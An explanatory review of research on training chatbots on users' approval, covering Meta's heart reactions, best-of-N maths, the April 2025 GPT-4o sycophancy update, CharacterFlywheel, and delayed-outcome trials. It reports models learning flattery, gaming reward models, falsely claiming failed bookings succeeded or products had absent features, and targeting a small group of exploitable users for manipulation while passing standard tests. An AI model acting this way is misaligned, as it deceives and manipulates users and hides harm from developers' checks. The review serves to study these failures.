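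The models trained on hearts became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their responses stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may be looking for comfort and a pleasant tone is easy to mistake for help. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals.

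Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they predict whether people keep using the chatbot. If the share of messages a new user gave a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This suggests that hearts reflect more than a momentary impulse. But continued use doesn't show that the chatbot solved the user's problem, since people may also come back because the problem remains unsolved.

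Gooding and Grefenstette's method, TRACE, predicts satisfaction from a conversation's timing and topics. It represents each message as a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together, then measures how the conversation moves from point to point. For example, a chatbot that repeats itself stays near the same point, and users in the study liked that less.

The researchers tested TRACE on 5,423 pairs of conversations from 76 people, always having it predict the ratings of someone whose data it hadn't seen. TRACE scored 74% on creative tasks, compared with 68% for a language model that read the transcript, but it scored lower than the language model in accessibility support, 71% to 75%. The two methods disagreed on 39% of the pairs, which helps explain why combining them worked better than using either alone.

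Gooding and Grefenstette describe TRACE as a predictor of success, but they validated it only against users' satisfaction ratings. They didn't test whether people had learned anything or solved their problem, and didn't train a chatbot on the score. Wang and colleagues note that search researchers treat satisfaction as the gold standard and define it as the user's perception that a search has met their need. That perception is accurate for many searches. A user who looks up a museum's opening hours will soon find out if the answer was wrong, but someone asking whether a mole is dangerous may not.

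### If people feel better because they expected to, has the conversation helped?

A conversation that leaves a user less distressed has arguably helped, even if the relief came from expecting it to help, because the user wanted to feel better and now does. The FDA's definition of clinical benefit refers to how people feel, not to what made them feel that way. With pain or distress, the feeling is itself the problem, and the remifentanil scans suggest that relief from expectation can be real. Someone who is finally calm enough to sleep has little reason to care whether a breathing exercise or their faith in it calmed them.

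Regulators usually still want a drug to do better than a placebo, because they need to know whether the drug caused the improvement. Patients who took the placebo may also have felt better.

Critics can reply that the relief may not last. A user who is calm at the end of a chat may be just as upset the next morning. But effects don't always fade with time. In the experiment on writing about trauma, the effect of expectation appeared only weeks later. Users' ratings of a chatbot can't settle whether relief lasts, because even steady ratings of helpfulness, like those in a four-week trial covered in a later section, show only that people kept finding the chatbot helpful.

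Deception is a more serious objection. A chatbot can raise expectations honestly, for instance by truthfully telling a user that an exercise has helped many people. But a reward based on users' reports favours whichever claim brings the most relief, true or not. A user who feels better after a false claim may rely on it later, perhaps by repeating a useless exercise during a panic attack. If a chatbot promises relief for every problem, users will eventually stop believing it, even when it is right.

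Feeling better can also delay effective care. Patients in the asthma trial felt better after using a placebo inhaler, but someone who felt that relief during an asthma attack might wait too long before using a real one. A user with depression who feels slightly better after every chat might put off seeing a doctor for months. How much this matters depends on the alternatives. For someone already on a waiting list for therapy, a little relief in the meantime may do no harm.

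Relief from expectation can be good for a user, but developers still have reason not to train on it. In the earlier example, version A's questions lowered distress as much as version B's weaker questions and its prediction of relief did together. A therefore helped as much as B if relief from expectation counts, and more if it doesn't, yet B's users reported more improvement. Encouragement can go with almost any advice, so it is a poor reason to prefer one piece of advice to another. A developer could add an honest prediction to version A and give users both the better questions and the encouragement.

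### What different reports can establish

The table shows how far a developer can rely on some typical reports, assuming that users answer sincerely.

| What the user reports | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| "The code now runs" | The program ran on the user's computer with the input they tried | It is secure, or gives correct results with other input |
| "That isn't what I asked for" | The answer missed what this user wanted | Other people who ask the same question would want a different answer |
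| "My headache is better" | The user is in less pain than they remember | The advice relieved the pain, or the cause is harmless |
| "I feel calmer" | The user feels less distressed at the moment | They wouldn't have calmed down anyway, or will still be calm tomorrow |
| "I felt understood" | The user experienced the conversation that way | The chatbot had an accurate picture of their situation |
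| "I feel less depressed" | The user's mood is better than they remember it being | Their depression has eased, which should also show in their sleep and daily life over several weeks |
| "Now I get fractions" | The explanation made sense to the user | They can solve a new problem next week |
| "You saved me hours" | The user thinks the work went faster | How long it would have taken without the chatbot |
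| "I now understand my marriage" | The user has an explanation that makes sense to them | The explanation is right, or acting on it would improve the marriage |
| "Thanks, that helped" | The user chose to say something friendly | What helped, or whether anything did |

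## What happens when a model is trained on users' approval?

When developers train a model on users' reports, the reports usually become more positive, as when the number of hearts rose at Meta. Whether users are better off depends on how closely the replies that earn good reports match the replies that help. A short calculation shows how poor that match has to be before training does harm.

### Picking the best of 16 replies

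Suppose a model writes 16 replies to the same message. The developer picks the one that would earn the best report and trains the model to write more like it. This method is known as best-of-N sampling, and Han and colleagues used it with four replies at a time. Change that would have happened anyway is the same for all 16. Leaving it and noise aside,

report = benefit + bias,

where bias combines the expectancy effect and reporting bias. Suppose both vary between replies along a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 point for benefit and 2 points for bias. Bias would vary more if, for example, the model could change its tone more easily than it could improve its advice.

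If a user's report is the sum of a reply's real benefit and an independent bias, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 points, the reports have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or 2.24 points. When reports follow a bell curve, the highest of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations, or 3.95 points, above the mean. Benefit and bias contribute to this gain in proportion to their variances, 1 and 4, so choosing the reply with the highest report raises benefit by 0.79 points and bias by 3.16. Only a fifth of the apparent improvement is real, but users are still better off on average than with a reply picked at random.

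The result changes if the most helpful replies tend to be the least comforting ones, as when a chatbot questions a user's side of a quarrel. Let b be the standard deviation of benefit, v the standard deviation of bias and ρ the correlation between them. The expected gain in benefit is then

1.77 × (b² + ρbv) / √(b² + v² + 2ρbv).

The top of the fraction is the covariance of benefit and report, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. The bottom is the standard deviation of the reports, which is always positive. Benefit therefore falls when b² + ρbv is negative, or

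ρ < −b/v.

In the example, the threshold is −0.5.

| Correlation between benefit and bias | Change in benefit | Change in bias | Change in report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.79 | +3.16 | +3.95 |
| −0.3 | +0.36 | +3.08 | +3.44 |
| −0.5 | 0 | +3.06 | +3.06 |
| −0.6 | −0.22 | +3.07 | +2.85 |

The reports improve by about three points or more in every row, so a developer who sees only the reports can't tell whether users are gaining or losing.

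A correlation can't be lower than −1, so selection can't reduce average benefit in this example unless bias varies more than benefit does. Noise is unrelated to benefit, so it slows progress but can't turn a gain into a loss. Choosing from more replies makes any gain or loss larger. With the best of 1,000, the factor of 1.77 becomes 3.24, and the loss in the last row grows from 0.22 to 0.40.

Even when training on reports does no outright harm, it can leave users with less benefit than they could have had. If the developer could pick the reply with the greatest benefit, users would gain 1.77 points instead of 0.79. This helps explain why the version Meta trained most heavily on hearts was less helpful than a version trained only on helpfulness and safety. Han and colleagues found that heart scores and helpfulness scores generally rose together, so hearts did not simply reward unhelpful replies.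 They attribute the lower helpfulness to a limit on how much training can change a model, which means that training for hearts leaves less room to improve helpfulness. Heart scores and safety scores, however, were negatively correlated.

### Why stronger training can reverse the result

The condition for harm doesn't depend on bell curves. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a general version for any feature of a reply that a developer can score. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Applied to benefit, and with β as the price of drift from the starting model, their result is

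change in average benefit = Cov(benefit, e^(r/β)) / average of e^(r/β),

where r is the reward and both quantities come from the replies the model wrote before training. If benefit and reward follow bell curves, the right-hand side reduces to Cov(benefit, r)/β, so the threshold is the same as before.

If scores don't follow bell curves, the effect of training can depend on how hard the developer trains. Hard training, with a low β, gives enormous weight to the highest-scoring replies, even very rare ones. For example, suppose half of a model's replies flatter the user and half are frank. Every frank reply scores 1. Of every 100 flattering replies, 99 score 0 and 1 scores 10. Frank replies score better on average, and picking the highest-scoring of 4 replies cuts the share of flattering replies from 50% to 8%. But picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 raises it to 99%, because at least one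 of them will almost certainly score 10. A developer who tested the reward only with light training would conclude that it discourages flattery.

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-N sampling made the model agree with users' mistakes more often on those questions and less often on the others.

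Optimising a reward model can reduce sycophancy on most questions and increase it on the rest. It has no effect where the model always gives the same kind of reply. For example, if a model is certain of a fact and never endorses the user's error, there are no sycophantic replies for training to reinforce.

The researchers suspect that ratings reward sycophancy more when the person who wrote the question also rates the replies. Someone who believes a falsehood will tend to prefer replies that agree with it, whereas an independent rater may know better. The researchers haven't tested this, but if they are right, users' reports are a riskier source of reward than annotators' ratings, because users always rate replies to their own messages.

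### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including newer data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

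Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but several harmless changes could combine to cause harm. For example, suppose the main reward is benefit − 0.5 × bias, so it discourages flattery.

| Change to the reward | Resulting reward |
|---|---|
| None | benefit − 0.5 × bias |
| Add users' reports with a weight of 0.3 | 1.3 × benefit − 0.2 × bias |
| Weaken the penalty on bias to 0.2 | benefit − 0.2 × bias |
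| Make both changes | 1.3 × benefit + 0.1 × bias |

Either change leaves flattery discouraged, but the two together reward it. The numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests and let a small number of users try the update. The test results generally looked good and the users seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and it decided to trust the users' response over the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision.

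The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. OpenAI judged the update by users' thumbs ratings, their preferences between two responses, and how much they used it. All three can improve if a model has learned to win approval by flattery.

This explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company has not reported retraining the model without the thumbs ratings, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused. Still, the case shows that a model can pass a test of user approval and be bad enough to withdraw within days.

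### Why Meta stopped short of training directly on thumbs-up

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed record of a chatbot trained to appeal to its users. It describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from a model that predicted which of two replies paid annotators would find more engaging. Other models predicted users' actions, such as tapping the thumbs-up or sending another message within ten minutes.

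After the public launch, Meta compared each new version with the current one in a seven-day randomised test. It measured breadth of engagement (how regularly the average user was active) and depth (how much active users engaged). Seven of the eight versions improved on both measures. Version 11, for example, increased breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%.

Version 12 was the exception. A reward model trained on conversations with the public rated its replies higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for the successful versions. But depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. Another reward model, trained on conversations with Meta's testers, rated version 12's replies higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies that one reward model rated too highly. The share of replies with emojis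 had also jumped around this time.

Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%. Later versions stayed within the limit and engagement rose again, but one failure is weak evidence for an exact threshold. The failure is still informative because the win rate usually predicted success but didn't when it was unusually high.

Meta decided not to use predicted thumbs-up directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, partly because of version 12. The researchers had also found four biases in the ratings. The last column of the table covers whether each bias would cancel out if the policy only had to choose between replies to the same message.

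| What affects the ratings | What a reward model learns from it | Does it cancel out? |
|---|---|---|
| Users skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, and give it to the final answer | To prefer long answers to questions | No |
| Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when compliments and good wishes are common | To prefer flattery and farewells | No |
| The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images | To recognise the type of chat instead of judging the reply | Yes, if every reply gets the same bonus |
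| Users who were already satisfied rate the next reply more highly | To score the user's earlier mood | Yes, if every reply gets the same bonus |

The preference for farewells also appeared in the experiment with hearts, on a different Meta product. The bias against clarifying questions could matter more for people who want help with a problem. A chatbot that asks what an argument was about before giving advice may help more, but the reward for asking comes several messages later, if at all.

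A bonus that cancels out when developers compare replies to the same message still does harm when they compare scores from different conversations. Meta found this when it tried to select difficult messages for training by looking for low average scores. Long conversations tended to score lower whatever their quality, so role-play and romance appeared four times as often as they should have. Meta switched to selecting messages whose possible replies varied widely in score.

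Meta continued to use predicted thumbs-up ratings, but only as an additional score when picking replies for the model to imitate. This limits how far training can push the model toward approval. The researchers say that using such signals well in reinforcement learning remains an open question.

A model can pick up bad habits during training that the reward doesn't encourage. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so the scores couldn't favour emojis. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. A developer who sees flattery increase during training should therefore check the conversations as well as the ratings.

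Meta aimed throughout to increase engagement rather than benefit to users. Version 12 failed because people didn't use the characters more, despite its high reward, and the other versions succeeded because usage rose. Neither result shows whether users were better off. Someone who gets good advice about a quarrel with a colleague might close the app and call the colleague, which would count against the version that gave the advice.

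### Do users approve of conversations that could mislead them?

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, compared users' ratings with signs that a conversation might do harm. It sampled more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Another Claude model checked each one for the potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

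A conversation could distort beliefs if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's suspicion that relatives were spying on them. It could distort value judgments if Claude called a user's partner "toxic" without asking what mattered to the user. It could distort actions when users handed over personal decisions, for instance by asking Claude for the exact wording of a message to someone they were dating and sending it unchanged.

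The researchers found that, for all three types of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it had a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations overall. The same pattern appeared within individual topics, so it doesn't arise only because people rate conversations about relationships more positively than conversations about software.

They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Ratings were well below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted judgments that weren't theirs, but above average where users had adopted false beliefs. In a separate sample of unrated conversations, some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most users who had come to believe a conspiracy theory continued to believe it.

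The low ratings after regretted actions are not very surprising, because the software identified such cases partly by the user's expressions of regret, and a person who has just told Claude that its advice was a mistake is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. The result doesn't show that users generally lower their ratings after experiencing the consequences, since many will never return to the conversation to say what happened.

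The high ratings from users who had adopted false beliefs matter more for training. These users didn't know anything had gone wrong, so they had no reason to complain. Collecting more such ratings wouldn't correct the error.

The study has several weaknesses as evidence about what training would do:

- Potential for distortion is not harm. A user may ask for a blunt opinion of a partner and get one that is right.
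- Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who look for confirmation may also be readier to give a thumbs-up for any answer.
- Users choose which conversations to rate. Anthropic notes that the sample probably contains too many very good and very bad ones.
- The software made mistakes. More than 95% of its severity ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so this is a lenient test.

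Serious cases were also rare. In a sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Moderate or severe potential for distortion of any type was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model of the kind Anthropic uses would favour such replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies then chose the reply it scored highest from sets of up to 32. The share of chosen replies that were potentially harmful changed little as the sets grew.

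In the selection formula, the covariance between the preference model's score and the harmful quality was close to zero. This is milder than the thumbs ratings alone would suggest, perhaps because of what else went into the preference model. But the preference model did not penalize these replies, even though Anthropic had trained it to favor honesty and harmlessness. The prompts were artificial, and the grading software sometimes gave different grades to replies with no apparent difference.

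### Can training harm a few users while the average improves?

Average results can hide harm because a chatbot can treat users differently. In the selection example, suppose benefit and bias are independent for 98% of users but have a correlation of −0.6 for the other 2%, perhaps because those users badly want to hear that they are right. Picking the best of 16 replies then raises average benefit by 0.77 points, compared with 0.79 if everyone were like the majority. A developer would hardly notice the difference, but those 2% of users would be worse off than without selection.

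*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulation in which language models played a chatbot's users and rated its replies. The researchers repeatedly retrained the chatbot on those ratings. Some simulated users gave good ratings to replies that were bad for them. Even when only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves, and it manipulated them while behaving well with everyone else.

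The chatbot also learned to deceive users about things they couldn't check. It learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when a technical error had made it fail, because simulated users gave poor ratings to replies that mentioned the error. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after training, and showed none when only 2% of users were exploitable.

All the users were simulated. The researchers designed them to reward manipulation, and describe part of the set-up as unrealistic. The chatbots were also small, even for 2024. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do so.

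Later work with real users supports some of these findings. In Han and colleagues' live test, the share of replies containing "bye" nearly tripled, to 2.0%, even with hearts weighted at only 0.1. OpenAI's experience also matches the finding that standard tests can miss the problem. But needless farewells and flattery are much milder than the behaviour in the simulation.

There is less evidence that real chatbots learn to single out vulnerable people. Sharma and colleagues found that potential for distortion was more common when users seemed vulnerable, for example because they were isolated or in crisis. Training on ratings could have contributed, but vulnerable people may also seek more reassurance and ask chatbots to make more decisions for them. The tests of GPT-4o and Meta's characters compared averages, which would not reveal a small group that fared worse.

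### Some errors in the reward do no harm

Mistaken ratings don't always make training worse. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) compared training on a perfect reward with training on a flawed one, and found that the effect of an error depends on which reply is scored wrongly and how often the model already writes that reply.

In the simplest version of their analysis, where learning about one reply doesn't affect any other, training pushes each reply up or down with a force of

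probability of the reply × (its reward − the average reward).

According to this formula, two kinds of error in the reward do little harm. Training makes replies with below-average rewards rarer, so it seldom matters if such a reward is somewhat too low or too high, as long as it stays below average and the reply isn't one of the best. For example, if users rate a useless reply 1 out of 10 when it deserves 3, training will discourage it either way. Errors about replies that the model almost never writes also have little effect.

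A rating error can help training when it lowers the score of a common but mediocre reply. Suppose a perfect reward gives 1 to the best reply, 0.8 to a mediocre one and −1 to everything else. The model writes the best reply 0.1% of the time and the mediocre one 10% of the time, so the average reward is about −0.82. The upward push on each reply is its frequency times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.162 for the mediocre reply and 0.001 × 1.82 = 0.0018 for the best one. The push on the mediocre reply is about 90 times as strong, and that reply soon displaces the better one. If users wrongly gave the mediocre reply −1 as well, only the best reply would be pushed up.

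Shang and colleagues proved that even with a perfect reward, a model can stay stuck on a mediocre reply for an arbitrarily long time if the best reply is rare enough at the start. They found a similar effect when they trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once. When the model found one instruction much easier at first, giving half the reward for following either one could lead it to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only replies that followed both could work better. When the two instructions were about equally easy, both reward schemes tended to work well.

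The proofs assume a single prompt and a much simpler model than a chatbot, so the researchers also ran a more realistic test. They trained four language models with 13 reward models and treated another reward model's scores as the true quality of the replies. Developers usually evaluate a reward model by counting how often it ranks two replies correctly. A score that ignored errors likely to be harmless was usually a better guide than this count to which reward model would produce the best results. But its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so developers still can't reliably tell in advance which errors will matter.

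The analysis suggests that users who underrate a pleasant but mediocre reply may do little harm, because they may push the model to find something better. But a user who wants comfort is likely to overrate such a reply. Chatbots already offer reassurance often, and Shang and colleagues count overrating a poor but common reply as harmful even when it still scores below the best one, because training can stall on it.

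Errors about rare replies can also do harm. The proof that they do little harm applies to a fixed amount of training, and the longer the training, the rarer a reply must be for the proof to hold. Farewells were rare before Meta trained its chatbot on users' heart reactions, but they were common enough for the training to make them more frequent.

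## What do outcomes measured days or weeks later add?

A user who rates a conversation as it ends hasn't yet had time to reconsider the advice or try it. If developers wait before measuring, they can capture some of the results. Two large randomised trials from 2025, both involving researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured how people felt straight after talking to an AI and how they were doing weeks later. In each trial, the groups differed on the immediate measure but not on the later one.

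### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of one language model that differed in how much they acted like a friend to the user. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of their own and took a personal interest in the user. The relationship-avoiding versions were cold and formal. To make them, the researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with befriending people, called a steering vector, and added or subtracted it in different amounts. Users can easily talk a model out of a manner set only by written instructions, but the steered versions kept theirs.

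Of the 2,028 UK adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned which version of the model each person talked to, whether they discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model had access to their earlier chats. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated it after each chat. Those who discussed personal matters also recorded their mood before and after. At the start and end of the month, everyone filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health.

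The table shows how much higher the relationship-seeking versions scored than the relationship-avoiding ones. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | When | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | After each chat | 2.5 points in 100 (1.4 to 3.7) |
| How engaging the model was | First chat | 11 points in 100 |
| How engaging the model was | Twentieth chat | 4 points in 100 |
| How helpful the model was | After each chat | 0.2 points in 100 (−1.9 to 2.3) |
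| Emotional health | After four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | After four weeks | 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Friendliness lifted people's mood a little after each chat but made no detectable difference to their emotional health after a month, and the interval around that estimate includes only very small effects. The lift in mood also seems to have shrunk across sessions. Mood after a chat fell by 0.12 points per session with the friendly versions and by 0.04 with the cold ones. If these trends are accurate, the friendly versions' advantage fell from a little over 3 points to a little under 2.

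The friendly versions also became less engaging over the month, while people came to like the cold ones more. A developer who trained on ratings from the first chat would reward friendliness more than two and a half times as strongly as one who used ratings from the twentieth, so later ratings would reduce the error without removing it. Kirk and colleagues also found that steering the model towards friendliness made it more sycophantic on standard tests, so rewarding friendliness may also increase flattery.

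Asking about helpfulness would have worked better than waiting. Helpfulness ratings showed no advantage for the friendly versions throughout the month. They also agreed with emotional health when people who discussed personal matters were compared with people who discussed policy. The personal group rated the model 4.3 points less helpful and ended with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, although they had found the model more likeable and engaging at the first chat. Two comparisons are limited evidence, and the physics students showed that people can misjudge what helps them, but helpfulness ratings came closer to the later outcome than engagement ratings did.

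The trial compared versions of a chatbot, so it can't show whether talking to any of them was better than not talking to an AI. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session and answered the questionnaires again about a month later. Compared with them, people who discussed personal matters for four weeks ended up no better off, while those who discussed policy did slightly better. The researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random, so this comparison is weaker than a randomized one. Most participants were not in distress, so they had less room to improve than someone who goes to a chatbot in despair.

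### One conversation about a personal problem

The other trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), found an immediate effect in the opposite direction. The researchers randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to nine groups and had them talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These groups differed in the chatbot's instructions and in the information it had about the user. The ninth group, an active control, talked about hobbies. Everyone answered many questions about mood, symptoms, sleep and well-being before the chat, straight after it and two to three weeks later. The researchers combined the answers into a single score. Such scores normally have a standard deviation of about 1.

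Right after the chat, well-being was 0.09 lower among people who had discussed a problem than among those who had discussed hobbies (interval −0.15 to −0.03). Two to three weeks later, it was 0.02 lower (−0.07 to 0.04), a difference indistinguishable from zero.

A reward based on well-being straight after the chat would have penalised conversations about problems for a difference that soon disappeared. A policy trained on that reward could have increased it by changing the subject whenever a user brought up something painful. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a reward based on immediate mood would have favoured friendliness that did not improve emotional health. Immediate measures can therefore be too low or too high, so a developer can't correct them by lowering every good report by a fixed amount.

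The drop of 0.09 is relative to the hobby group, and Luettgau and colleagues think talking about a hobby gave people a temporary lift in mood. So the conversations about problems may have upset people very little, or not at all. The later result shows only that these conversations helped people as much as the ones about hobbies, which may not have helped at all.

One version of the chatbot did do better at the later measurement. When it had information about the user's background, questionnaire answers and problem, people's well-being two to three weeks later was 0.05 higher than when it had none (interval 0.01 to 0.08). They were also slightly more likely to say they had followed its advice (77.7% against 73.6%). The finding needs repeating, because the researchers made many comparisons and the well-being interval only just excludes zero. If it holds, the delayed measurement would give developers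 a reason to prefer one version based on how people fared afterwards.

### Asking for feedback after simulated consequences

Waiting weeks for every label would slow training, and some users would suffer the effects of bad advice in the meantime. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), which simulates the consequences instead and asks for feedback afterwards.

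The main example in the RLHS paper is an online shop. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot answers questions about three televisions whose specifications only it can see. The customer then buys one of them or none. In ordinary training, the customer would judge the chatbot at this point. In RLHS, a language model acting as a simulator first reveals whether the chosen television has 8K resolution. The customer then picks the better of two conversations, and the developer trains the chatbot on these choices in the usual way. A language model also played the customer, so the researchers could produce 10,000 training pairs without any real purchases.

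To see whether customers were better off, the researchers gave each decision a value. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the highest possible value was 1. After training on immediate feedback, one small model had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average value of its customers' decisions was −0.71. It had learned to claim features the products lacked. After training with hindsight, its average satisfaction rating was lower, at 0.41, but the average value of the decisions was higher, at 0.18.

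Liang and colleagues then trained another small model in each of these ways and had 200 people shop with one of the two resulting chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding and again after learning whether the product met their requirement.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
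| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers who chose to return the product) | 64% | 23% |

The ratings before the outcome were almost equal, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no hint that one chatbot was misleading its customers.

The shoppers spent no money of their own, and the researchers told them what to look for. The task also suits the method unusually well, because one fact about the product determines whether the advice was good. Simulating the outcome is much harder when a user asks how to make up with a colleague, because the simulator must predict what the user will do, how the colleague will react and how both will feel a month later.

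Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as the chatbot's words can't change what the simulator predicts about the world. For example, a false claim about a television's resolution can persuade a customer to buy it, but doesn't change the actual resolution. When the researchers used the small chatbot model itself as the simulator, the value of customers' decisions fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 after immediate feedback.

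This argument applies better to deception than to bad advice. Suppose the simulator wrongly predicts that an apology ends every quarrel. The chatbot can't cause this error, but it can exploit it by telling every user to apologise, including those who did nothing wrong. Training would reward this advice because it scores well, just as training on hearts rewarded "bye". Replacing users' predictions with a simulator's therefore removes one source of error but adds another. Users who like the chatbot may also still rate it generously after learning the outcome.

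The simulation must also run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping it after N steps is at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst rewards possible in one step, and γ, a number below 1, is how much each step counts relative to the one before. The share of everything at stake that falls after the cut-off is γ^(N+1). If a step is a day and γ is 0.9, two weeks of simulated consequences leave out 21% of what matters. If γ is 0.99, they leave out 86%. A fortnight may be enough for a headache remedy, but not for advice about leaving a job. The proof also covers only what happens after the cut-off, not mistakes within the simulation. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with many stages will need a simulation that adapts as events unfold.

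### Placebo responses that last for months

Trials of surgery suggest that placebo responses can last much longer than a few weeks, so improvement measured weeks later may not be real benefit. Some patients in these trials get a sham operation, in which the surgeon may sedate them and insert a scope but leaves out the step that is supposed to work. *A meta-analysis of temporal changes of response in the placebo arm* (Wartolowska, Gerry and colleagues, 2017) combined 47 such trials with 1,744 participants. Patients typically went six months without learning which operation they had received.

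After a sham operation, patients' own reports improved by 0.68 standard deviations and stayed about the same for at least a year. Objective outcomes, such as weight, improved by only 0.28 at first, and that improvement shrank by about 0.03 a month. At that rate it would be gone after about nine months. Wartolowska, Feakins and colleagues (2016) looked at pain in the same set of trials in an earlier paper, *The magnitude and temporal changes of response in the placebo arm*. Pain improved by 1.04 standard deviations after two weeks, 0.80 after six months and 0.90 after a year. Nearly all of these patients had the sham procedure only once.

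Expecting relief may not have produced all or even most of this. Only one of the 47 trials had an untreated group, and in 79% of the trials patients could also use standard medicines or other treatments. Regression to the mean would explain the steady reports well, since patients who have returned to their usual level have no reason to get worse again.

Chatbot users' problems, too, have more time to change on their own before a delayed report, so change that would have happened anyway can account for more of that report than of an immediate one. Two weeks after a chat about a quarrel, the quarrel may be over and the user's distress down to 2, with or without the chat.

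Change that would have happened anyway can also make a harmless chatbot look dangerous. Luettgau and colleagues counted the people whose scores on short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety had clearly worsened by the follow-up. About 6% to 8% had got worse, with little difference between those who had discussed a problem and those who had discussed a hobby. Without the hobby group, a developer might have concluded that the advice had caused the decline.

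### Memory and loyalty in later answers

If a developer waits weeks to ask users whether a chatbot helped, the users will have forgotten more of how they felt before using it, and their answers will be more prone to the memory errors that Conway and Ross found. Both chatbot trials avoided this for their main results by asking people how they were doing at the time, before the conversations and again at the end.

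Luettgau and colleagues also asked a question that does depend on memory: "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who said they had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. But the gap was just as large in the hobby group, where the advice might have been about gardening or board games. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that some people may tend to report both following advice and feeling better, perhaps because they think the researchers expect it. People may also misremember what they did.

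Users can also become loyal to a chatbot, and this loyalty has time to grow before a delayed measure is taken. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, users of the friendly versions said they were 6 points sadder out of 100 when the week's conversations ended. After four weeks, they were 5.8 points more inclined to seek companionship from AI in future. Meanwhile, people's sense that the model understood them declined, and did so faster with the friendlier versions.

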